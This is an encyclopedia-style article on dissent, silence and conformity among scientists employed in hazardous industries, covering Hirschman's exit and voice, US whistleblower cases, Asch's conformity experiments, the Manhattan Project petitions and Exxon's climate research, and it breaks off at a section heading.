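# Dissent and conformity among scientists employed in hazardous industries

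## Dissent, silence and conformity among employed experts

An employed expert is a scientist or engineer who gives their employer specialist judgment about its products or plans. Examples include a toxicologist at a drug company and a researcher who tests AI models for the company that trains them. These experts sometimes conclude that a product is more dangerous than their employer believes or admits. Some then dissent by stating their disagreement with a finding, decision or strategy, inside or outside the organisation. Others conform by stating or acting on the employer's view, whether from conviction, pressure or habit. The best-documented conflicts of this kind come from nuclear weapons, oil, tobacco, pharmaceuticals, spaceflight and aviation. Since about 2018, similar conflicts have appeared at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

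Experts inside a firm see test results, fault reports and design changes long before a regulator does, and they know which tests nobody ran. But the firm has power over them, because they depend on it for their salary, their access to laboratories or computers, and their standing among the colleagues who best understand their work. Experts in a narrow speciality are even more dependent, since only a handful of employers may want their skills. An outside critic risks far less but has to work from whatever the company publishes. Resigning does not fully solve the problem, because former employees' knowledge goes out of date and a confidentiality agreement may forbid them to disclose the part that matters.

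### Voice, exit and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses open to people who think an organisation is going wrong, and his terms for them have become the usual ones. They can choose exit, which means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns, or they can use voice, which means trying to change the organisation from within by complaining, arguing, petitioning or other means.

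The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who could plausibly leave. But where leaving is easy, the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses the people most likely to complain. In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty is an attachment that holds people back from exit and so gives voice more time to work. It can also keep people in an organisation too long. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War in private but stayed in government, where colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters and could discount their objections because everyone knew in advance what they would say.

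When an employed expert resigns over safety, the employer loses someone who was worried about it, and the replacement may worry less. The resignation does good mainly if outsiders learn something from it. Confidentiality agreements can prevent that, as can non-disparagement agreements, which forbid even criticism of the employer that reveals no secrets.

### What an expert can object to

Employed experts may dispute a technical finding, such as an estimated failure rate. They may also accept the findings but oppose a single decision, such as shipping a product with a known fault. Others may think that their employer is breaking the law. Some object to the employer's strategy because they think the organisation should not be building the product at all, or not so quickly.

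Experts who disagree with what their organisation is trying to do, which is called strategy dissent, lack the supports available in other disputes. A repeated test or a better analysis can settle a dispute over a finding. A single decision has a date, a person who makes it and usually a written standard. An alleged breach of law can be checked against a statute and often reported to an agency. But owners and managers are entitled to choose what to build. Their choice rests on forecasts that nobody can check for years, and internal complaints about it go to the people who made it. Experts therefore have good reason to present a worry about strategy as a complaint about a measurement or a regulation, even when that is not their main worry.

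American courts have drawn much the same line. In 1975 Grace Pierce, who directed a research section at Ortho Pharmaceutical, was the only medical doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a diarrhoea drug for infants, children and the elderly. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety was then disputed. The team agreed at first that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months. Then everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently on a directive from the marketing division. She objected in a memorandum and told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project. About five weeks later, by her account, she learned that her superiors considered her unfit for promotion, and she resigned and sued.

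In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey created a new protection for employees but ruled that it did not cover Pierce. Until then, an employer in the state could generally dismiss anyone without a fixed contract, for any reason. The ruling allowed employees to sue over a dismissal that violated "a clear mandate of public policy", which might come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or, in some instances, a professional code of ethics. The court found that Pierce had not identified a clear enough mandate. She had testified that saccharin was controversial and that she did not know whether using it was unsafe, and Ortho could not have tested the drug on people without approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The majority considered the dispute a difference of medical opinion about lawful research, and predicted chaos if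 one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

Justice Pashman, dissenting, replied that recognised codes such as the Declaration of Helsinki rely on the individual doctor's judgment of risk, and that Pierce should have had a trial. The majority's fear of chaos seems exaggerated. Ortho had already reassigned Pierce and could continue without her. Damages would have made punishing her more expensive without giving her a veto. Still, she objected to only one project, and an objection to a company's whole direction would presumably do no better under the same test.

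A federal statute protects U.S. government employees who blow the whistle, which means disclosing wrongdoing or danger as an insider to someone who may be able to act on it. The statute, in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, excludes disclosures about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" from its definition of a protected disclosure, unless the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure also reveals one of several listed wrongs. These include a breach of law and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

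Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the US nuclear security agency, lost on both grounds. He claimed that he was denied a promotion because he had argued for a new satellite payload to detect nuclear explosions, which his supervisor wanted to stop funding. In *Standley v. MSPB* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit called this a policy dispute. The law required the Defense Department to maintain its ability to detect explosions from space, but it named no particular device. The court also accepted an earlier finding that the danger Standley described had not been shown to be "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future". The decision sets no precedent, but the same court applied the rule again in *Hansen v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2018), quoting an older ruling that the whistleblower act "is not a weapon in arguments over policy". It rejected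 an army health adviser's complaints about staffing but allowed the adviser to pursue an accusation that a superior had put herself in a nursing role for which she was unqualified during the treatment of Afghanistan's president.

Such rules most disadvantage experts who warn early, because the evidence is usually still thin when they first see a danger. Pierce openly acknowledged that her evidence was thin, which helped to lose her the case.

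### Agreement, pressure and silence

Agreement with an employer is hard to interpret because it can have several causes that look alike from outside. People apply to firms whose aims they share, so many employees may agree with their employer before they start work. Once there, they hear their colleagues' arguments daily but seldom hear critics' arguments. Company rules on public speech keep some doubters quiet while letting enthusiasts talk. Employees with mortgages and unvested shares have a motive to find reassuring arguments convincing, often without noticing it. The employer's strategy may also be right, and the people closest to it may be its best judges.

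The psychologist Solomon Asch, in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), described a way to separate what people see from what they say. Groups of seven to nine male students took turns announcing which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer before the real subject spoke. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter never yielded, while some yielded nearly every time.

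Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but majorities larger than three added little. Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person in the room gave the correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Errors fell to 9% even when the lone dissenter chose a line further from the truth than the majority's.

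Subjects lost the benefit of having a partner when the partner changed sides. In one version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and the subject's errors rose to about the level of people who had faced the group alone throughout. When the partner instead left the room, with the excuse of an appointment with the dean, part of the benefit lasted.

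Asch interviewed every subject afterwards. Some of those who yielded had decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Others suspected that the group was following its first speaker like sheep, but went along anyway. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done it.

These figures may not apply well to engineers. A 1980 British replication by Perrin and Spencer found almost no conformity, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. Their subjects were students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, who may be more willing than most people to trust a measurement. But Asch's subjects had no career at stake and could easily see the right answer, whereas a design review often depends on data that competent people interpret differently. The 36.8% rate is therefore no guide to conformity in a workplace. The effect of a single ally is better supported,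 because it appeared in several versions of the experiment.

Research in real workplaces addresses the question more directly, though with weaker designs. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at one university. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Another quarter or so could speak only to certain people or on certain subjects, and most of these could discuss a particular task or project but not broader concerns about the organisation, a distinction the courts also made.

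Twelve of the 40 kept quiet because they feared a label such as "troublemaker", 11 because they feared damaging a relationship, and 10 because they thought that speaking would change nothing. Nine feared being punished with the loss of a job or a promotion. One research engineer had kept quiet to avoid offending a partner in the firm who gave him access to information. Another had noticed that "employees who are rewarded are the ones who go along with the plan". If these reasons are typical, a ban on dismissing dissenters deals with only part of the problem. Later work by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, which included a laboratory experiment and two surveys, found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* summarises that work.

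Of the 34 people who had stayed silent, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it. Many of them therefore worked with someone who could have been the ally that Asch's subjects needed, but nobody had spoken first.

The sample was small and fairly young, and few of the volunteers were scientists or engineers. They knew the study's subject beforehand and described events from memory. Milliken and colleagues suspected that their figures understated how common silence was, because MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up. The interviews are better evidence of why employees keep quiet than of how many do.

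### Seven conditions for dissent

Seven conditions bear on whether employed experts dissent and whether anything follows when they do.

1. Access to the evidence. Managers who divide up a project or restrict its files can leave each specialist with too little knowledge to object.
2. A channel to someone who can decide. An immediate manager often cannot change the plan and may have drawn it up. A formal dissent channel is a written procedure that carries a disagreement past that manager and requires an answer.
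3. Freedom to speak or publish outside. Contracts, secrecy rules and company review of scientific papers can all remove it.
4. Outside options, meaning the jobs, money and standing that a person would still have after leaving. They make exit affordable and, by Hirschman's argument, give voice more weight.
5. Legal protection against retaliation, which covers dismissal, demotion, exclusion, legal action and other harm that an employer imposes because someone dissented. Researchers have studied how often whistleblowers suffer it, and legislators have begun to write statutes for AI employees.
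6. Colleagues who will join. Besides the effect that Asch measured, a group is harder to dismiss as one difficult person.
7. An outside body able to act, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature. The New Jersey judges could treat Pierce's objection as premature partly because the FDA stood between the drug and any patient. Where no such agency exists, that argument fails.

These conditions can partly replace one another. Someone with a secure post elsewhere needs less legal protection, and a good internal channel makes publication less urgent. Some conditions achieve little alone. A right to report a danger, for example, does not help much if the agency that receives the report has no power over the product. The conditions also help mistaken dissenters as much as correct ones, so an organisation that provides them has to expect some false alarms.

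### Which cases become known

Most of what is known about dissent by employed experts comes from cases that ended in an accident, a lawsuit or a leak, because inquiries and courts open company files. In other cases the internal memoranda usually stay private, which hides several kinds of case. An engineer who persuades a manager to fix a fault leaves little trace, and one who says nothing leaves even less. An engineer who predicts a disaster that never comes is soon forgotten.

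The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often dissenters are right, and how often employers ignore or punish them. They are more useful for tracing how a warning moved through an organisation and who stopped it. Even a full court file may not show whether the dissenter was right. Pierce's lawyer conceded that she did not intend to ask a jury to decide whether saccharin was safe, so the case never tested her worry about the formula. To learn how reliable such warnings are, someone would have to count the objections that experts raised to products and launches that turned out fine, and few organisations keep such a count.

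## Manhattan Project scientists and the use of the atomic bomb, 1944–1946

General Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan Project, the United States Army program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its scientists worked mainly at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the Met Lab), at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed and assembled the bombs. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Once they no longer feared this, some began to question the weapon's purpose. Their objection was strategy dissent, because they accepted the project's measurements and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

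### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, acted first. In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was lodging and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. *Rotblat Account* describes this as a disagreeable shock. By the end of the year it was evident that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go back to Britain.

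The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier alleging that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. But Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable, and the chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

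Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. The Army let him leave on condition that he kept quiet, so his colleagues could learn nothing from his departure. Byers's *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (2002) quotes Groves's note of a conversation three months later, in which the under secretary of war asked whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves answered that he had heard no rumours of it.

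Rotblat gathered several explanations for why other scientists stayed. The most common was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and meant to join the debate over the bomb's use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

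### The Franck Report

By early 1945 the Met Lab had finished its main tasks, including the design of the reactors that made plutonium. According to *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016), this gave its scientists time to think about the future. One of them was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the American bomb effort in 1939. In a March 1945 memorandum he complained that there was "no mechanism" by which the scientists could reach the people making policy.

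Szilard tried to get his memorandum to President Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard recalled that Byrnes argued that Congress would want results for its two billion dollars and that the bomb might make Russia more manageable. When Szilard warned that Russia might soon have a bomb too, Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium.

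Groves called the visit a grave breach of security. Szilard recalled that Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago project, calmed the uproar by appointing a committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck to consider whether and how to use the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* instead traces the committee to a 2 June briefing, where Compton told his staff about the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy. The Interim Committee had agreed the day before that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, so Franck's committee was taking up a question that Stimson's advisers had already answered. Byers writes that Compton seems not to have told his staff about the Interim Committee's advice, but doubts that he was unaware of it.

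*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued first that the United States could not keep its lead. Scientists abroad knew the basic physics, Russian researchers could retrace the American steps within a few years, and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, probably had uranium. Having more bombs than a rival would not make the United States safe, because the rival might be tempted to strike first and could destroy many American cities at once. The report concluded that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. Every country had reason to want an agreement, so the report saw mistrust as the obstacle and warned that a surprise attack with the new weapon would create a great deal of mistrust.

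The committee therefore proposed to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime alliance was called, "on the desert or a barren island". The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the allies and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. For readers who thought international control hopeless, the committee argued that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start, because it would soon be able to make bombs from much more common materials and needed five or six years to build a large stock. Other governments would enter the race more reluctantly if they had to guess whether the weapon worked.

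The committee forecast well on the question closest to its expertise. It thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Szilard recalled that Compton and two senior government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had expected this to take perhaps fifteen years.

Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memorandum. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005) describes Compton as doubting the recommendations but urging Stimson to study them, while Byers thinks that he meant to blunt the report's effect. Stimson then asked a Scientific Panel for its view of the report. The panel consisted of Compton himself, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos.

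In its reply of 16 June, the panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it (Atomic Archive, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, 1945). But it rejected the main proposal, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that Franck's committee wanted a demonstration for the allies, to prepare for arms control, whereas the panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The panel's doubts were reasonable, because the fireball from a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, few officials would have seen it, and the explosion would have left no lasting evidence of destruction. A bomb on a forest near Tokyo, however, would have flattened and burned trees across about three kilometres.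 Von Hippel and Yoshida think this could "possibly" have done as much to end the war as destroying two distant cities did.

The Army's censorship of the report suggests that its tone caused offence. A censor inked over some sentences in every copy and changed others. One of these sentences had urged that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone".

### Szilard's two petitions

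By July 1945 Szilard thought he could no longer stop the attack, and wanted the scientists to put their opposition on record. He chose moral grounds because Franck's committee had already argued from expediency. In his covering letter to colleagues (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*), he compared their position with that of Germans who had failed to protest against Nazi crimes. He wrote that those Germans would have risked life and liberty by protesting, whereas the scientists risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

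In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, Szilard asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard 1945). He called them a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed. Szilard remembered that they included all the leading physicists and many of the leading biologists, but hardly any chemists. The chemists he asked replied that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it.

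Szilard rewrote the petition after some colleagues offered to sign a milder text. The new version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, no longer calls the bombs a means of annihilating cities or compares American bombing with German bombing. The earlier draft had allowed that the case might change if Japan refused published surrender terms, but it ended with an unconditional request not to use the bomb. In the new version, Szilard asked Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard also added that America's lead obliged it to show restraint, an argument more likely to appeal to people who thought mainly about national security.

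Szilard and 69 others signed this version, only 11 more people than had signed the previous one. About 20 of the 70 had job titles in chemistry. If Szilard remembered the first list correctly, the softer wording brought in chemists, while some of the original signers dropped out.

Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian-born physicist, took the petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists wrote their own version. They asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it "without restriction", and to give Japan time to consider. The microbiologist Howard Gest, who signed there as a young chemist, later searched the archives. His paper *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* reports a total of roughly 150 signatures across the sites: at least 67 at Oak Ridge, 18 on another petition of 13 July, and 67 on the 17 July petition, for which the usual figure is 70. More people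 might have signed the Oak Ridge petition if military authorities had not stopped its circulation because the text implied that a bomb was nearly ready. Colleagues who favoured using the bomb wrote counter-petitions, and the Army officer who forwarded the papers blamed Szilard for provoking them.

### A poll with two readings

At Compton's suggestion, Farrington Daniels, the director of the Met Lab, also polled the staff that July. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels 1945) reports that he gave the question to eight section chiefs, who showed it to some members of their groups one at a time. Each voter put the number of one of five options in an envelope. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

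| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily best for securing "prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost to our armed forces" | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", and then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon is employed" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Hold an "experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", and then offer "a new opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapons" | 39 | 26% |
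| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but hold a "public experimental demonstration" to show what they can do | 16 | 11% |
| 5. "Maintain as secret as possible all development of our new weapons" while choosing to "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's district engineer, added the responses for the poll's first two options and reported in his memoirs that 61% had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added those for the second and third and reported that 72% had favoured a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Gest compared the two totals, accepted the magazine's, and called the Army's account of the poll inaccurate.

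Both sums depend on the 69 people who chose option 2, and it is unclear how they understood it. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a naval base and then pausing, or bombing empty ground. Compton told Nichols that this option matched his own preference. Compton had signed the panel's endorsement of direct military use a month earlier, so he presumably took the option to mean an attack.

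Only 15% of those polled wanted military effectiveness alone to decide how the bomb was used, and 83% chose an option that included some kind of demonstration. Most wanted a warning or a pause before full use of the weapon, but only 13% chose options 4 or 5, which ruled out military use.

### How the petition failed to reach Truman

Franck and several others agreed with the petition but would sign only if it went through official channels. Szilard suspected that officials would shelve it until the war was over, but he gave in. On 19 July he handed it to Compton, asking that only the person authorised to open the President's mail open the envelope.

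Compton sent the papers to Nichols on 24 July, urged speed, and enclosed the poll. Nichols passed them to Groves the next day and recommended forwarding them to the President "with the proper comments". He explained that this would help to control scientists with political ideas and "confine their activities to proper channels", and added that the papers as a whole supported the plan to use the bomb. Groves kept them until 1 August and then sent them by messenger to Stimson's office, where an assistant, George Harrison, put them in the secret file. Truman, who had been at the Potsdam conference, was about to sail home and was still at sea when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

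The papers took 13 of the 18 days before Hiroshima to reach Stimson's office. In May 1946 the Interim Committee's secretary, R. Gordon Arneson, wrote a memorandum explaining why they were not sent on to the President. He said that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the President was out of the country. The last reason is weak, since Harrison had cabled the result of the first bomb test to Stimson at Potsdam, where the President was, on 17 July. The second is hardly better, because the panel's four members included the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories and had rejected the Franck Report a month before most of the signers signed anything.

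Groves, meanwhile, already had Szilard under surveillance and was looking for grounds to act against him. On 4 July he asked Winston Churchill's science adviser, Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), what Szilard had discussed with him in Washington in 1943. Evidence that Szilard had revealed secrets could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act. Lindemann's reply, in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945), did not help Groves. Lindemann recalled that Szilard had worried about an arms race but had declined to discuss a technical point, and judged that "his security was good to the point of brusqueness".

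After Hiroshima, Szilard prepared to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret. An intelligence officer, guessing at the reason, wrote to Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government declassified the petition only in the late 1950s.

The other signers had less standing to protect them. Few continued in weapons work, according to *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016), because many could not get security clearance and others objected to it. Two lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates on which many left the project. In a note to the petition, Gene Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but many scientists left when the war ended, and the lists do not record why anyone left.

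### Chicago and Los Alamos

Scientists at Los Alamos had as much reason as those at Chicago to think about the bomb's use, and probably knew more about its effects, but no petition circulated among them. They were still rushing to assemble the weapons, while the Chicago scientists had finished their main work. Byers reports that the physicist Richard Feynman said late in life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined the project.

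Secrecy also kept the groups apart. Groves limited workers to what they needed to know for their jobs, so many did not know they were building a bomb and could hardly object to its use. The Army told scientists at Chicago to meet only in twos and threes. Younger staff held seminars anyway, but at first did not know their seniors were discussing the same questions. Shortly before the test, the Army banned all telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos.

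Szilard asked Edward Teller, a friend at Los Alamos, to collect signatures there, but Teller refused. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that happening to have worked on the weapon gave scientists no special right to decide its use, and that using it in combat might convince the public that another war would be fatal. Decades later, Teller told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of helping by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller said he was ashamed of having listened. Oppenheimer was himself advising the government on how to use the bomb at the time.

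The letter does not mention Oppenheimer, and Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin's view that Teller had probably agreed with Oppenheimer all along. Teller may therefore have refused out of conviction, deference or both, and he may not have known which himself. Another Los Alamos scientist, the chemist Lilli Hornig, thought the petition was a good idea but believed the military had already decided.

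Scientists at Chicago had spare time, a persistent organiser and a director willing to forward papers he disagreed with. Those at Los Alamos had none of these, and their director opposed the petition. Because the laboratories differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

### What the petitioners did not know

The signers knew little about the military and diplomatic situation. On 18 June Truman and his commanders had reviewed plans to land on the Japanese island of Kyushu on 1 November and heard a range of casualty estimates. American codebreakers reading Japanese diplomatic cables learned on 12 July that the emperor wanted Soviet help in ending the war, and a few days later that the foreign minister still rejected unconditional surrender. The Soviet Union had secretly promised to attack Japan. Officials were also arguing about whether to let Japan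 keep its emperor, which was the most important of the surrender terms Szilard wanted Truman to publish.

The Allies published terms at Potsdam on 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. A defender of the bombing can therefore argue that Truman met the petition's main condition without having read it. But the terms left out the promise about the emperor that some of his advisers thought essential, and the warning did not mention an atomic bomb. Historians still disagree about whether a clearer offer would have led Japan to surrender. In Burr's account of the dispute, Gar Alperovitz reads the cables as evidence that Japan would have surrendered on softer terms, while Herbert Bix thinks it probably would not have, even with a guarantee for the emperor.

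A demonstration might also have failed to achieve what the scientists hoped for diplomatically. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who are sympathetic to the Franck Report, doubt that a demonstration would have restrained Stalin or created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the destruction of two cities did. Their doubt about the taboo is close to Teller's argument.

These are serious reasons for not letting the petitioners decide, but weaker ones for keeping their views from the President. The Army's own secrecy rules had kept the petitioners ignorant, and not everyone with better information disagreed with them. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee and still urged on 27 June that Japan be warned. Some of the best-informed officials were also badly wrong about matters the scientists understood, such as Russian uranium.

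### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

After Japan surrendered, the Army asked the scientists to stay silent. Nichols wrote to Szilard that the limits on disclosure still applied and that loose talk "must be controlled". Most scientists complied because they inferred that public debate might upset international negotiations. Then the physicist Samuel Allison said in a speech that he would give up atomic energy and study the colour of butterflies if secrecy continued. Nichols flew to Chicago to ask for patience, and promised that everyone could testify once a bill reached Congress.

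The War Department's bill, known as May-Johnson after its sponsors, reached Congress on 3 October 1945. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the bill was vague about peaceful uses of atomic energy and proposed a commission whose two most powerful officials could in some circumstances be military officers. The House Military Affairs Committee held a one-day hearing and heard only supporters. That day, Compton told the Chicago scientists that the Army had wanted their silence so that the bill could pass without "unnecessary discussions".

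Szilard took this to the *Chicago Sun*, which printed it on the front page. He and the physicist Edward Condon then went to Washington, where an adviser to a trade-union federation introduced them to sympathetic congressmen. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge campaigned against the bill, and under public pressure the committee reopened its hearing for one more day. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, Fermi's former assistant, spoke against the bill, and Compton and Oppenheimer spoke for it. According to Szilard, the bill then stalled in the House Rules Committee and never came to a vote of the full House, but the National WWII Museum says it passed the House and stalled in the Senate. The bill failed, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge.

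Many of the same people were involved as in July, and Los Alamos, under Oppenheimer's influence, had again taken the Army's side. But Hiroshima had made the bomb public, so scientists could now discuss it with reporters. According to the American Physical Society, the Army had also created an unusually well-connected network by gathering researchers in a few laboratories. With the war over, the scientists could return to university work, so Allison's threat to leave was credible.

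The biggest change was probably that the Army now needed Congress to act. In July the petitioners had to persuade the president to reverse a settled plan within weeks, and the Army controlled their access to him. By October they only had to delay a bill, and could appeal to committees, newspapers and rival government departments. Szilard found that the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, resented having had the text for only half a day, and that a White House adviser already disliked it. The cause was also easier to join. Opposing the use of the bomb had meant possibly prolonging a war, and most of the atomic scientists had at first supported the bombings, whereas no soldier's life seemed to depend on military control of peacetime research.

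The Atomic Energy Commission, created in place of the Army's plan, withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Nichols, by then the commission's general manager, had written the charges, and Teller testified against Oppenheimer.

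## Climate researchers at Exxon, 1977 to the 2020s

Hardly any of Exxon's climate researchers objected in public when the company began casting doubt on climate science, although it had let them publish their work. Many of the atomic scientists had protested even though the Army kept their work secret.

### The research programme

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon Research and Engineering, told the company's Management Committee that people were most likely changing the climate through carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A year later he told a wider audience of Exxon scientists and managers that, by independent estimates, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2 to 3°C, and the poles by as much as 10°C. He thought the need for hard decisions about energy might become critical within five to ten years. Inside Climate News reconstructed these briefings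 from company documents and interviews in *Exxon's Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels' Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*.

Exxon responded by paying for research. Henry Shaw, who led the early work, wrote in 1978 that the company needed a team able to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". Between 1979 and 1982, its researchers measured carbon dioxide in the air and sea from a supertanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, on a route between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. They wanted to know how quickly the oceans absorb the gas, because what stays in the air can warm the planet. Exxon budgeted more than $1 million for the project over three years, when its research division was spending about $300 million a year. In 1980 the company also assembled a group to build computer models of how the climate responds to emissions.

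In September 1982, Roger Cohen, head of theoretical sciences at Exxon's corporate laboratories, wrote that a "clear scientific consensus" had emerged that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and that the results of Exxon's own modelling agreed. Cohen warned that publication might attract reporters, given what Exxon sold, but argued that withholding the results would breach the company's "ethical credo on honesty and integrity". Exxon took his advice, and its researchers published at least three papers on the work in 1983 and 1984.

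Cohen was asking for something Exxon also wanted. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) quotes a 1978 memorandum on the "great public relations value" of the research. A 1982 letter said the research let Exxon speak with authority on the subject, which would matter if governments moved to limit fossil fuels. Exxon's managers could also accept the science without changing the business. A 1982 company primer told them that heading off global warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion", but that significant changes in energy use would be premature while the science was so uncertain.

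Supran and Oreskes write that Exxon ended the programme's major research projects in the early 1980s amid budget cuts, and Inside Climate News describes further deep cuts in staff after oil prices collapsed in the middle of the decade. From then on, the company's published climate science depended largely on Haroon Kheshgi, who joined in 1986 and co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications that Supran and Oreskes collected. Kheshgi also worked on reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. He contributed to the chapter of its 1995 report that found a "discernible human influence on global climate", and helped write the 2001 summary for policymakers.

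### Advertising and lobbying

People other than its scientists decided what Exxon told the public. In 1980, with help from a public relations firm, the company drew up a communications plan aimed at "opinion leaders who are not scientists", and by 1988–89 one of the plan's aims was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. After the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to the Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun, Exxon helped found and lead the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of large companies that opposed limits on emissions. In October 1997, two months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing that waiting 20 years to act was unlikely to significantly affect temperatures in the middle of the next century.

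Technical advice sometimes reached the lobbyists without changing the advertising. In 1995, four years before it merged with Exxon, Mobil co-wrote a primer for the Global Climate Coalition that described the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. In 1997 Mobil ran an advertisement in *The New York Times* saying it was still unknown whether, or how much, emissions from human activity were heating the earth.

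### Comparing the papers with the advertisements

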